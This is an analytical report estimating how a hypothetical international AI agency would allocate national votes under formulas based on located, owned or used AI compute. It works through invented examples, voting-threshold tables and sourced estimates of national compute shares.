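# Estimated national vote shares in an AI agency under compute, chip-making and investment formulas

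## How a capacity formula turns national figures into votes

In weighted voting, the members of a body hold different numbers of votes. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank have used it since the 1940s. Most international organisations instead give each state one vote, or act only when every state agrees. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) estimates that about 20% of intergovernmental organisations used weighted voting in the period after the Second World War. This rough figure comes from an informal review that draws partly on conversations with language models.

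Voting weights usually follow something that members can measure. Intelsat, which ran a global communications satellite network from 1964, tied votes to each member's use of the system. At ITER, the international fusion project, votes follow contributions, with the EU holding 45.6% and the six other members 9.1% each. The IMF assigns votes in two steps, as *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) explains. A formula based on GDP, openness to trade, economic variability and reserves helps to set a member's quota. The member then gets one vote for every 100,000 units of quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member.

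A capacity formula applies the same idea to AI by turning a measured national quantity, such as AI chips or investment, into a share of votes. The main argument for it is that powerful states join an organisation more readily when their votes reflect their power. By Forethought's account, the United States wanted weighted voting in the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, did not get it and stayed out. An AI agency without the leading powers would have little to supervise. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute (the computing capacity of AI chips) has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

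Compute also has a practical advantage over "AI leadership" because it can be audited. Cloud providers already meter, log and bill it, and the World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) argues that outsiders can check it much as they check emissions at a smokestack.

Under this arrangement, weaker states can lose vote after vote, and Forethought lists lower compliance among the weaknesses of weighted voting. In an AI agency, the state with the most chips would also hold the most votes in the body that supervises chips. Several proposals therefore distribute power differently. Under the draft treaty text *Article III*, each member of an AI agency's Executive Council has one vote. *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* favours weights based on population and GDP, at least at first. The draft in *An International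 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the United States and China, as the leading AI powers, a veto each, without assigning vote shares.

### No agency uses such a formula

The agency and its voting formulas are hypothetical. In September 2026, Norway and Finland proposed an international body that could set standards and help to verify compliance, which the Norwegian prime minister compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (A News, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General was still asking states to set up a framework with independent oversight by 2027 (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

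The nearest thing to a new standing organisation is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). Its Council is to decide by consensus or, failing that, by two thirds of the members present and voting, according to the legal scholar Magliveras (2026). Each member's vote counts equally, regardless of how many chips it has.

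Searches up to November 2026 found no published calculation of the vote shares that a capacity formula would produce. Two published figures come close. William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" proposal, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), gives the United States 52% of the votes, but he chose that number for political feasibility rather than deriving it from chips or spending. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) states that the United States controls about 75% of global AI compute. That would be its vote share only if every country with AI compute joined and votes depended on compute alone.

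### The basic formula and its four choices

The arithmetic is short:

vote share of a state = (capacity of that state ÷ total capacity of all members) × 100%

In an invented example, state A has 1,200,000 AI chips of a standard type, state B has 500,000 and state C has 300,000. The total is 2,000,000, so A gets 60% of the votes, B gets 25% and C gets 15%.

Four choices fix the result before anyone does the division, and negotiators would fight over each of them.

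An agency could base votes on chips in data centres, the output of chip factories, sales of chip-making equipment or money spent on AI. Each measure favours a different set of countries.

Suppose an American cloud company installs 100,000 chips in Malaysia. Counting compute by location credits the chips to Malaysia, while counting it by owner credits them to the United States. Neither rule is obviously right, because the host government can inspect the building or cut off its power, but the owner decides what runs on the machines. *Enhancing Global AI Governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes a Global Compute Registry that would record the ownership, location and capacity of large computing clusters. An agency would need roughly this information to apply either rule. Without such a registry, researchers have to piece national figures together. Epoch AI, for instance, works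 from customs records and data on domestic production.

Votes depend on the date of the figures. Vote shares are relative, so a state can add chips and still lose votes. If A doubled its stock in a year while B added a fifth and C stood still, B would drop from 25% to about 18%. Real shares also move quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 63% of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. If an agency updated its figures every five years, its votes would be based on old figures for most of that time.

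Only members' capacity goes into the total. If C leaves the invented agency, A rises from 60% to 70.6% and B from 25% to 29.4%, even if neither adds any capacity. The effect could be very large in practice. Twenty-two countries had signed the Norwegian and Finnish appeal by 22 September 2026, but the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France and Italy had not, as Diario de Pernambuco reported in *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026). If those signatories had founded an agency on their own, they would have divided all of its votes among themselves while holding at most about 18% of the compute in Epoch AI's estimate, which gives the United States 72% and China 10%.

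### Passing and blocking decisions

The power a vote share gives a state depends on the rule for passing decisions. The majority requirement is the percentage of all votes that a decision needs to pass. Reaching exactly that percentage is enough unless stated otherwise. A blocking minority is a state or group whose votes exceed 100% minus the majority requirement, so no decision can pass without its support. A state has a sole veto if it is a blocking minority by itself, and sole control if it meets the majority requirement by itself.

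The invented states behave quite differently under three voting requirements. The last, 85%, is what the IMF requires for amendments and quota changes.

| Majority requirement | Smallest groups that can pass a decision | Votes needed to block | Sole control | Sole veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A (60%) | more than 50% | A | A |
| Two thirds | A and B (85%); A and C (75%) | more than 33.3% | none | A |
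| 85% | A and B (85%) | more than 15% | none | A and B |

*Assumed: the three vote shares (A 60%, B 25%, C 15%) and the majority requirements. Calculated: everything else. No figure describes a real state.*

If a decision needs at least 50% of the vote, A can pass it alone, and B and C can't stop it. (Many real bodies require more than half, because with "at least 50%" two equal camps could pass contradictory decisions.) At two thirds, A still has a veto but needs the support of B or C to pass anything. B and C can also block A together, since their combined 40% is more than a third. At 85%, B has a veto of its own.

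When a decision needs 85% of the votes, C cannot block it with exactly 15%, because A and B together hold the other 85%. One more vote would give C a veto. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips with built-in enforcement of agreed rules, gets this threshold wrong. It considers a system in which a decision needs *k* of *n* votes and gives the number of votes needed to block it as *n* − *k*, which is 15 when *n* = 100 and *k* = 85. The correct number, in whole votes, is *n* − *k* + 1, or 16 in this example.

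The paper's wider argument still holds after the correction. A major state without enough votes to block decisions would have reason to fear that others might combine against it, for example by passing a rule that throttles the type of chip it mostly uses. It would probably care more about whether its share was large enough to block than about whether it was 30% or 32%.

Vote share is therefore not the same as influence, as Kurz (2016) stresses in *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*. The Banzhaf index, one standard measure of influence, counts how many of the groups able to pass a decision would fail if a given state left. For the invented agency with a two-thirds majority requirement, the counts are three for A, one for B and one for C, so B has the same influence as C despite having ten percentage points more of the votes. At 85%, the counts become two, two and zero, so A and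 B have equal influence and C, with 15% of the votes, has none. Kurz found that Banzhaf shares in the real IMF are also rather sensitive to the majority requirement.

### From chip design to data centre

Which side of the line a state falls on depends on the quantity the agency counts, and the candidate quantities come from different stages of the same production chain.

Chip-making starts with design. Nvidia, in the United States, designs the best-known AI chips but leaves the manufacturing to others. Chip factories need specialised equipment and materials. The most important machine is the extreme ultraviolet lithography system, which prints the finest circuit patterns and which ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. The next stage is fabrication, in which the chips are made on discs of silicon. Leading-edge fabrication means making logic chips with the most advanced processes, such as those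 used for AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI calculations). TSMC, in Taiwan, is the dominant company in leading-edge fabrication.

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Very few companies make HBM, chiefly SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A shortage of it can hold back a country that has processors. Epoch AI estimates that China's Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 without access to foreign memory. Packaging joins the processor and memory into a single unit. Manufacturers then build these units into servers, and a data centre operator installs them, often in a country that took no part in the earlier steps.

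A country can be indispensable to AI while owning few of the chips that run it. The Netherlands, for example, would get few votes if the formula counted installed chips, but a great many if it counted lithography machines produced. The reverse would be true of a country that buys chips but makes none.

### Counting different chips in one unit

Data centres hold many kinds of AI chip, from old, slow ones to new, fast ones, so analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents instead of simply counting chips. One H100-equivalent is the AI computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022. Analysts multiply the number of chips of each type by that type's speed relative to an H100, then add up the results. A country with 100,000 H100s and 200,000 chips that run half as fast has 200,000 H100-equivalents.

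H100-equivalents make it possible to compare data centres that use different chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's own Ascend chips, but Epoch AI can still estimate that it has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. The conversion requires judgement, because chips differ in how fast they handle different kinds of calculation, and a rating by peak speed ignores memory, networking and whether the machines are switched on. An agency that used H100-equivalents would have to write the exact conversion into its rules, since a change in the rating of one Chinese chip would change countries' shares of the vote.

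### The countries in the tables

Every share table has the same fourteen rows, the standard country list:

- United States
- China
- Taiwan
- South Korea
- Japan
- Netherlands
- rest of the EU
- United Kingdom
- United Arab Emirates
- Saudi Arabia
- Malaysia
- Singapore
- India
- all others

The table lists some states for their place in the production chain and others for their data centres or their spending. The Netherlands has a separate row from the other 26 EU members because of ASML; adding its row to "rest of the EU" gives the EU total. "Rest of the EU" and "all others" are groups of states, so a large figure in either row gives no single government a veto, and the states in it may well vote against each other.

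Taiwan has its own row in all the base tables, although its membership of any agency would be disputed because of its diplomatic status. Counting its factories in another row would assume an answer to that dispute, and would shift a very large block of votes under a formula based on leading-edge fabrication. Each table labels its figures as sourced, calculated or assumed.

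## Votes by the AI computing power located in each country

The simplest capacity formula gives each state votes in proportion to the AI chips on its territory. On the best current estimate, the United States would have about 72% of the votes, China about 10%, and all other countries combined about 18%.

The two large figures come from the AI Chip Imports explorer, a database that Epoch AI launched in October 2026 and updated on 12 November. It covers compute that countries have acquired since 2022, including chips that China makes itself. Searches up to November 2026 found no reliable breakdown of the other 18% by country, so the smaller holders' shares can only be given as ranges.

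The 72% is an average over a period in which the American share rose. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data, the United States received 60% to 63% of the world's new AI compute each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The average is close to the later figures because most of the world's AI compute was added recently. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. If sales had grown at that rate since 2022, about three quarters of the total would have arrived in 2025 and the first half of 2026. Weighting the yearly American shares accordingly gives about 72%, which matches the overall share.

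Counting chips instead of computing power would nearly double China's votes. Banyan Hill estimates that China has 18% of the world's AI chips but less than 10% of the computing power, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. An agency might prefer to count chips because that would be easier for its inspectors, but the United States would have a strong reason to refuse.

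### From customs records to national shares

Epoch AI's customs-based estimate, like any other of its kind, has to go through roughly these steps:

1. Start in Taiwan. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips there, as the journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, so Taiwanese exports capture most of the world's supply at a single point.
2. Pick out the AI hardware. Customs offices file goods under numeric codes, and Nvidia puts its servers under 8471.50 and its accelerators under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware. These codes also cover ordinary computers, so the code alone can't distinguish an AI server from a cheap laptop.
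3. Convert trade into computing power. Customs forms record things like value and weight, so researchers need to know which chips a country was buying and at what price.
4. Follow goods that move on. If a country imports chips and then exports them inside servers, the compute belongs to the country that receives the servers.
5. Add the chips that never cross a border, above all those that China makes and keeps.
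6. Divide each country's total by the world total.

Steps 4 and 5 can change the result a lot. In a hypothetical year, Taiwan exports 100 units of compute: 50 to the United States, 30 to Mexico, 15 to Malaysia and 5 to Germany. China makes another 5 units for itself, so the world total is 105. Mexican factories build their 30 units into servers and send 28 of them to the United States. Smugglers also move 5 units from Malaysia to China.

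| Country | Share by first destination | Share after declared re-exports | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 47.6% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| Mexico | 28.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Malaysia | 14.3% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| Germany | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| China | 4.8% | 4.8% | 9.5% |

*Assumed: all shipments and China's production. Calculated: the percentages, which may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding. No figure describes real trade.*

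Without the correction for re-exports, the United States would lose more than a third of its votes and Mexico would appear to be a major AI power. The last correction doubles China's share in this example, and it requires data beyond declared trade.

Real trade figures have the same problems. According to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, the largest importers of processor chips in 2023 were Hong Kong, China, Singapore and South Korea, which together took more than half of the world total. The United States imported a much smaller share than its data centres would suggest. Hong Kong's top rank reflects its role as a trading hub. Votes based on raw import figures would therefore favour places where chips are shipped through or stored.

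Server assembly adds another border crossing. The Taiwanese companies Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron build most of the world's AI servers, and Tom's Hardware reports that they are expanding their factories in the United States and Mexico. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a language model to sort the detailed product codes in US trade data by whether the goods go into AI infrastructure. He found that Mexico and Taiwan together account for about half of US trade in these products, and that Mexico matters for both exports and imports. A chip may therefore enter Mexico as a component and leave as part of a server. American parts also go to Mexico for assembly and come back, so adding up every crossing will count some hardware twice.

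Errors caused by smuggling are harder to correct. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024–25 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is visible because Chinese customs recorded the arrivals. If neither country had recorded the shipments, the chips would have stayed in Malaysia's total, and a capacity formula would have given Malaysia votes for chips running in China.

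This uncertainty matters most for China's share. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents, including about 1.3 million that China obtained legally or made itself. With the low and high smuggling estimates, the total would be about 1.6 million and 2.9 million. If the 10% in the explorer corresponds to the median, China's true share is between 8% and 15%.

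Some chips have left the factory but not reached a data centre. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to enter mainland China. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so these chips would be roughly 2% of the world's AI compute in November 2026. Customs data show them in Hong Kong, but none are running. An agency would have to decide whether a chip counts towards votes when it arrives or when it is switched on, and whether Hong Kong's imports count as China's.

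The conversion in step 3 is also open to dispute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip Nvidia designed to stay within US export rules. They count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. But its memory is fast, and ChinaTalk argues that it may be better than an H100 at inference (running a finished model for users). If the agency rated chips by inference and treated an H20 as equal to an H100, these H20s would carry almost seven times as much weight.

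China would not necessarily gain from such a change. Epoch AI's own inference index accounts for memory and communication between chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips provide about 73% of the world's capacity by this measure, against 50% by peak arithmetic speed. The countries with the newest American chips would gain most. The index is still new, and when Epoch AI tested it on one model, Kimi K3, the Blackwell GB300 system delivered only about half of the predicted output. An error of that size is tolerable in research but would cause problems in a rule that allocates votes.

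### The older count of known clusters

Before the explorer existed, people usually estimated national shares from Epoch AI's list of AI clusters, groups of AI chips that work together as one large computer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the dataset. Researchers identify individual clusters, record each one's location and peak speed, and add up the speeds by country.

The list gave the United States about 75% of the world's cluster performance in May 2025 and China about 15%. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* adds that the EU had less than 5%. The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI* cites a 2025 Epoch AI estimate that gives China about 10%, followed by the EU, Norway and Japan. *Compute Power by Geography*, by Visuals for Humans, later used 482 clusters from the list with known locations and put the United States at 77.6% and China at 10.8%.

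These American figures are within a few points of the explorer's 72%. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the list covers 10% to 20% of the world's cluster performance, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI*, which cites Epoch AI's documentation. If the list covers 15% of the total and the United States has 75% of that part, the American share of the whole could be anywhere from 11% to 96%, depending on where the rest is located. Neither extreme is believable, but the list covers too little to show whether the true figure is 70% or 78%.

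The problem is worse for smaller countries. Norway probably ranks above Japan because a few of its large sites happen to be on the list. One more disclosed cluster could double a small country's share, and a company that keeps a site secret could reduce the host country's votes. If votes were actually allocated by capacity, governments would have a reason to disclose more, which would change the list.

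Customs data can capture chips that end up in small or undisclosed sites, while the cluster list contains only sites that researchers have identified. This gap is larger for China, which discloses little about its computing infrastructure. The Federal Reserve (2026) therefore treats the Chinese entries as lower bounds, since they cover only verified systems.

The list should therefore understate China's share, but its 15% is higher than the explorer's 10%. Timing explains some of the difference. The explorer includes the first half of 2026, when 78% of new compute went to the United States, and the later reading of the cluster list also puts China close to 10%. Uneven coverage may explain the rest. If researchers missed an even larger proportion of clusters outside China, the list would overstate China's share even while understating its total compute.

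For an agency, the explorer's approach is the better starting point because it is meant to cover all chips. The cluster list is still useful for checking particular places. If customs data showed a million AI chips in a country but researchers could find no large data centre there, the chips would probably have been shipped elsewhere.

### Planned data centres and the Gulf states

The cluster list also includes sites that companies have announced but not built. Counting these alongside working data centres has produced some remarkable rankings. In 2025, the data-visualisation site Voronoi published one that puts the United Arab Emirates second in the world, with more than 23 million H100-equivalents, and Saudi Arabia third, with more than 7 million. Mreža's *Tko predvodi utrku u AI čipovima i infrastrukturi?* gives the ten leading countries a total of 79 million across 496 clusters and names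 Epoch AI's dataset as the source.

The UAE figure alone exceeds the number of H100-equivalents then installed worldwide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* announced a database of chips sold or delivered, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported the database's total in January 2026 as just over 15 million.

The ranking lists the number of chips in each country and their combined computing power. Dividing the combined power by the number of chips gives the power each chip would need to have, which is enough to show what went wrong.

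| Country | H100-equivalents | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Share of the ranking's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.6 million | 5.7 million | 7 | 50% |
| United Arab Emirates | 23 million | 188,000 | 122 | 29% |
| Saudi Arabia | 7 million | 54,000 | 130 | 9% |
| South Korea | 5.1 million | 20,000 | 255 | 6% |
| India | 1.2 million | 500,000 | 2.4 | 2% |
| China | 0.4 million | 628,000 | 0.6 | 0.5% |

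*Sourced: H100-equivalents and chips (Voronoi, rounded) and the ten-country total of 79 million (Mreža). Calculated: the last two columns.*

No chip on the market has the computing power of 122 H100s, and even the American figure of 7 per chip is too high for working hardware. Google's recent TPUs are among the most powerful accelerators, and each is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports shipments of roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents. The ranking most likely includes the full planned capacity of future sites, while its chip counts leave out most of the chips those sites would need.

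The error is especially clear for South Korea. The ranking places it fourth in the world, but *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) lists it among the US allies with no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation.

If an agency based its votes on this ranking, the UAE and Saudi Arabia would together hold about 38% of them, mostly for facilities that had not been built. China would fall to half a percent, partly because little information about its plans is public. The Federal Reserve left China out of its own chart of planned clusters for the same reason. Such figures can also be imprecise. The chart's 2030 total, for example, includes some clusters with no stated completion date.

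Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects totaling 5 gigawatts (GW) in the UAE and 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia, where there are three projects of 1.5, 1 and 1 GW. The Decoder reports that the world's 15 million H100-equivalents needed a little over 10 GW in early 2026, or about 1.5 million per gigawatt. At that rate, the UAE's projects would hold about 7.5 million H100-equivalents and Saudi Arabia's about 5 million. Both numbers would be higher by the time the chips were installed, because newer chips do more work for the same power.

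The amount of computing power already running in the UAE and Saudi Arabia is much less certain. The ranking's chip counts are a rough guide, although they may include some planned chips. The UAE's 188,000 chips would have been about 1.3% of the world's installed compute at the start of 2026 if they were all H100s, or about 3% if they were all as powerful as Google's recent TPUs. The same calculation gives Saudi Arabia between 0.4% and 0.9%. Even under the more generous assumption, the two countries together would have had about 4%.

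The UAE may well build its planned data centres sooner than most countries. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model of data centre investment, the United States and the UAE rank highest, largely because major projects move fastest there. The main risk to the UAE is war. In the model, an 18-month delay caused by conflict in the Middle East drops it to fourth place. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow the expansion of data centres and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

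A formula could avoid the problem by counting only chips that inspectors have seen in operation. Countries with large plans would object that their votes lagged behind their investment, but giving votes for announced capacity would encourage every government to announce more, since announcements cost nothing.

### How quickly the shares could change

The world's stock of AI chips grows so fast that a country's share can change a lot in a single year. If the total grows by a factor of *g* over the year, a country's new share is:

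new share = old share ÷ *g* + share of new installations × (1 − 1 ÷ *g*)

The formula follows from simple bookkeeping. If the world starts with 100 units of compute and *g* is 2.6, it ends with 260, of which 160 are new. A country with 1% starts with 1 unit. If it receives 5% of the new chips, it gains 8 units and ends with 9 out of 260, or about 3.5%. (The calculation ignores chips that owners retire during the year.)

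The better value of *g* for the near future is 2.6× a year, the growth in total capacity between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 in Epoch AI's data. Emberson's earlier estimate, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, is higher, at an average of about 3.3× a year since 2022, but that period includes a surge in 2023.

| Country | Old share | Share of new installations | New share if *g* = 2.6 | New share if *g* = 3.3 |
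|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state that builds quickly | 1% | 5% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Small state that builds nothing | 1% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| United States | 72% | 78% | 75.7% | 76.2% |
| China | 10% | 4% | 6.3% | 5.8% |

*Sourced: both growth rates, the old shares of the United States and China, and the American share of new installations (first half of 2026). Assumed: both small states and China's 4%. Calculated: the new shares.*

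With growth of 2.6× a year, about 62% of the world's AI compute is less than a year old at any time. After two years without new chips, a country would keep only about 15% of its original share. To keep its full share, it would have to buy the same proportion of the world's new chips every year, however large its existing stock.

The quick-building state in the table would need only one campus of about 0.8 GW. If computing power grows 2.6× in a year from 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, it increases by 24 million. The state's 5% of that increase would be 1.2 million, and a gigawatt supports about 1.5 million. One large project, completed on time, could therefore more than triple a small country's votes. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil have all announced projects of at least 1 GW.

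Because new installations matter so much, so does construction speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, and that even doubling its electricity price would cost less. In their ranking of countries, a one-year delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Building a year faster would raise India from fifth to second. A government could probably gain more votes by speeding up permits and grid connections than by offering subsidies.

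IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States will have 80% of global computing power by 2028. Under the growth formula, if the United States keeps receiving 78% of new chips and the world total keeps growing 2.6× a year, its share of the total reaches about 77% in mid-2028. At that rate its share can never pass 78%, because a country's share of the total moves towards its share of new installations. To reach 80% by mid-2028, the United States would have to receive an average of about 81% of all new chips for two years. That is only a little above its share in early 2026, so the claim is ambitious but possible.

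Europe 2031 projects that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have about 11% of the world's compute by the end of the decade. It projects 21 GW for Europe in 2031 and assumes that Europe's share will be lower than 11%. The United States and China would then together have more than 78%, compared with about 82% today. The combined influence of all other countries would therefore depend mostly on how those two voted, much as it does on current figures.

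The announced Gulf projects are large compared with today's stock, but they would earn a small share of the votes under the same forecast because other countries would also have built more. If 21 GW is less than 11% of the total, the world would have more than 190 GW. The UAE's 5 GW would then be worth less than 2.7% of the votes and Saudi Arabia's 3.5 GW less than 1.9%, even if both countries built everything they have announced. These figures treat every gigawatt as equal, although countries with newer chips would get more compute from each one.

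### Estimated vote shares

Only the American and Chinese figures in the share table have a direct source. For the other rows, the best available evidence only narrows the range. The EU had less than 5% of the cluster count, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes the roles of the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan as marginal.

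A Hindi-language explainer on chips and electricity by the news outlet ABP Live gives India's share as 1.6%, without citing a source. Shares for Malaysia and Singapore are hard to estimate because both handle hardware that may be on its way elsewhere. Malaysia also has substantial data centres of its own, and NDTV reports that the Chinese company ByteDance uses 36,000 advanced chips there through a cloud provider. If each of those chips is equivalent to between 1 and 2.5 H100s, together they make up between 0.2% and 0.6% of the world's AI computing power at the start of 2026. Taiwan's share is hard to estimate for a different reason, which is that chips that stay on the island never appear in its export records.

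The central estimates below add up to 100%, so they can be used to test majority requirements. Except in the first two rows, they are judgements within the ranges and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

| Country or group | Central estimate | Range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 68–78% | Epoch AI's explorer; later cluster count for the upper end |
| China | 10% | 8–15% | Epoch AI's explorer; range from smuggling estimates |
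| Taiwan | 1% | 0.3–2% | Little direct evidence |
| South Korea | 1% | 0.2–2% | No major known site in operation |
| Japan | 1.5% | 0.5–3% | Behind Norway in the cluster count |
| Netherlands | 0.5% | 0.1–1% | Part of the EU's share |
| Rest of the EU | 3.5% | 2–5% | EU below 5% in the cluster count |
| United Kingdom | 1% | 0.5–2% | Marginal in the cluster count |
| United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 0.5–4% | Chip counts; new sites could raise it |
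| Saudi Arabia | 0.5% | 0.1–1.5% | Chip counts; new sites could raise it |
| Malaysia | 1.5% | 0.5–4% | Data centres, but uncertain re-exports |
| Singapore | 1% | 0.3–3% | Uncertain re-exports |
| India | 1.5% | 0.5–2% | One published figure of unclear origin |
| All others | 3.5% | 2–8% | Remainder, including Norway, Canada and Australia |

*Compute by location, acquired since 2022, with every country as a member. Sourced: the central estimates for the United States and China. Calculated: China's range and the 18% left for the other twelve rows. Assumed: the lower end of the American range, and the central estimates and ranges in all other rows. The ranges cannot all reach their upper or lower ends at once, because the shares must add up to 100%.*

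## Votes by the computing power that national companies own or use

If an agency credited every AI chip to the home country of the company that owns it, the United States would have about 80% of the votes, compared with 72% if chips were credited to the country where they are installed. China would have about 8.5%, including chips smuggled in despite US export controls. Crediting chips to the home country of the company that uses them would raise China's share to about 11%, and Malaysia could lose almost all of its votes.

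### One data centre, several claimants

An American company's data centre in the UAE can count for either country, and some sites could also count for a third. The 36,000 chips in Malaysia for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, are Nvidia B200s, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. ByteDance was not going to own them. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* names the buyer as Aolani and the seller as Aivres. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes Aivres as the American arm of the Chinese server maker Inspur.

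The chip mixes in Epoch AI's smuggling data imply that one B200 equals about 2.5 H100s. The cluster would then equal about 90,000 H100s, or 0.4% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Counting compute by location would give the cluster's votes to Malaysia, counting by owner would give them to Aolani's home country, and counting by user would give them to China.

The state that hosts a data centre has a good claim to the votes for its computing power, because no foreign government can inspect the building or cut off its electricity without the host's consent. An agency that relies on inspections needs host states as members, and votes are one way to attract them. Location is also harder to manipulate than a company's nationality, since a company can move its headquarters much more easily than a data centre.

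A company that owns chips keeps the profit from them and chooses where to install the next batch. Its home government can regulate both through the parent company. To decide a company's nationality, an agency could borrow a test that US export law already uses. According to Quartz (2026), the Commerce Department confirmed in May that a seller of advanced chips needs a licence if the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in China, even when the buyer operates elsewhere.

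Countries that host data centres may also have less control over computing power than the location of those centres suggests. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that advanced chips bound for the UAE need an American licence, except in transactions that involve only preapproved companies. The UAE can switch off a data centre on its soil, but it needs the US government's cooperation to get advanced chips for a new one.

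Votes based on where computing power is located suit an agency that mainly inspects sites. If the agency mainly sets rules for the companies that train large models, votes based on ownership or use work better, because those companies can move their work to another country when a host country becomes strict.

### How Epoch AI counts owners

The best public data on ownership come from Epoch AI. It estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies owned just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

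Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) starts with estimates of how many chips of each type the makers have sold or built for their own use. It then divides each type among the large owners, using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and Epoch AI's own study of the biggest data centres. It puts all mainland Chinese customers into a single category.

Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. If it were a state, it would have more votes than all countries other than the United States combined. Almost 4 million of those H100-equivalents come from its own TPUs, for which Epoch AI gives a confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. That interval is 1.4 million wide, which is more than the total of about 1.2 million that all Chinese companies had acquired legally or from domestic factories.

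The data also cover only chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei, which matters most for China. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Alibaba will increasingly train its models on hardware from its own subsidiary, T-Head, whose chips would earn China no votes under this count. Coverage is weaker before 2023, but the stock has grown so fast that chips from those years make up little of it. Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026 because the figures were not yet final.

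American companies outside the five largest also own compute. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis that uses Epoch AI's data, attributes about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, or 80%, to the main US cloud providers. That count includes smaller firms such as CoreWeave, which rents chips to AI developers. The AI developer xAI had about 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Adding xAI to the five largest companies gives a minimum of 74% for the United States, and adding it to the cloud providers gives 83%. A central estimate of 80% is reasonable, but there is less evidence for it than for the five largest companies' 71%.

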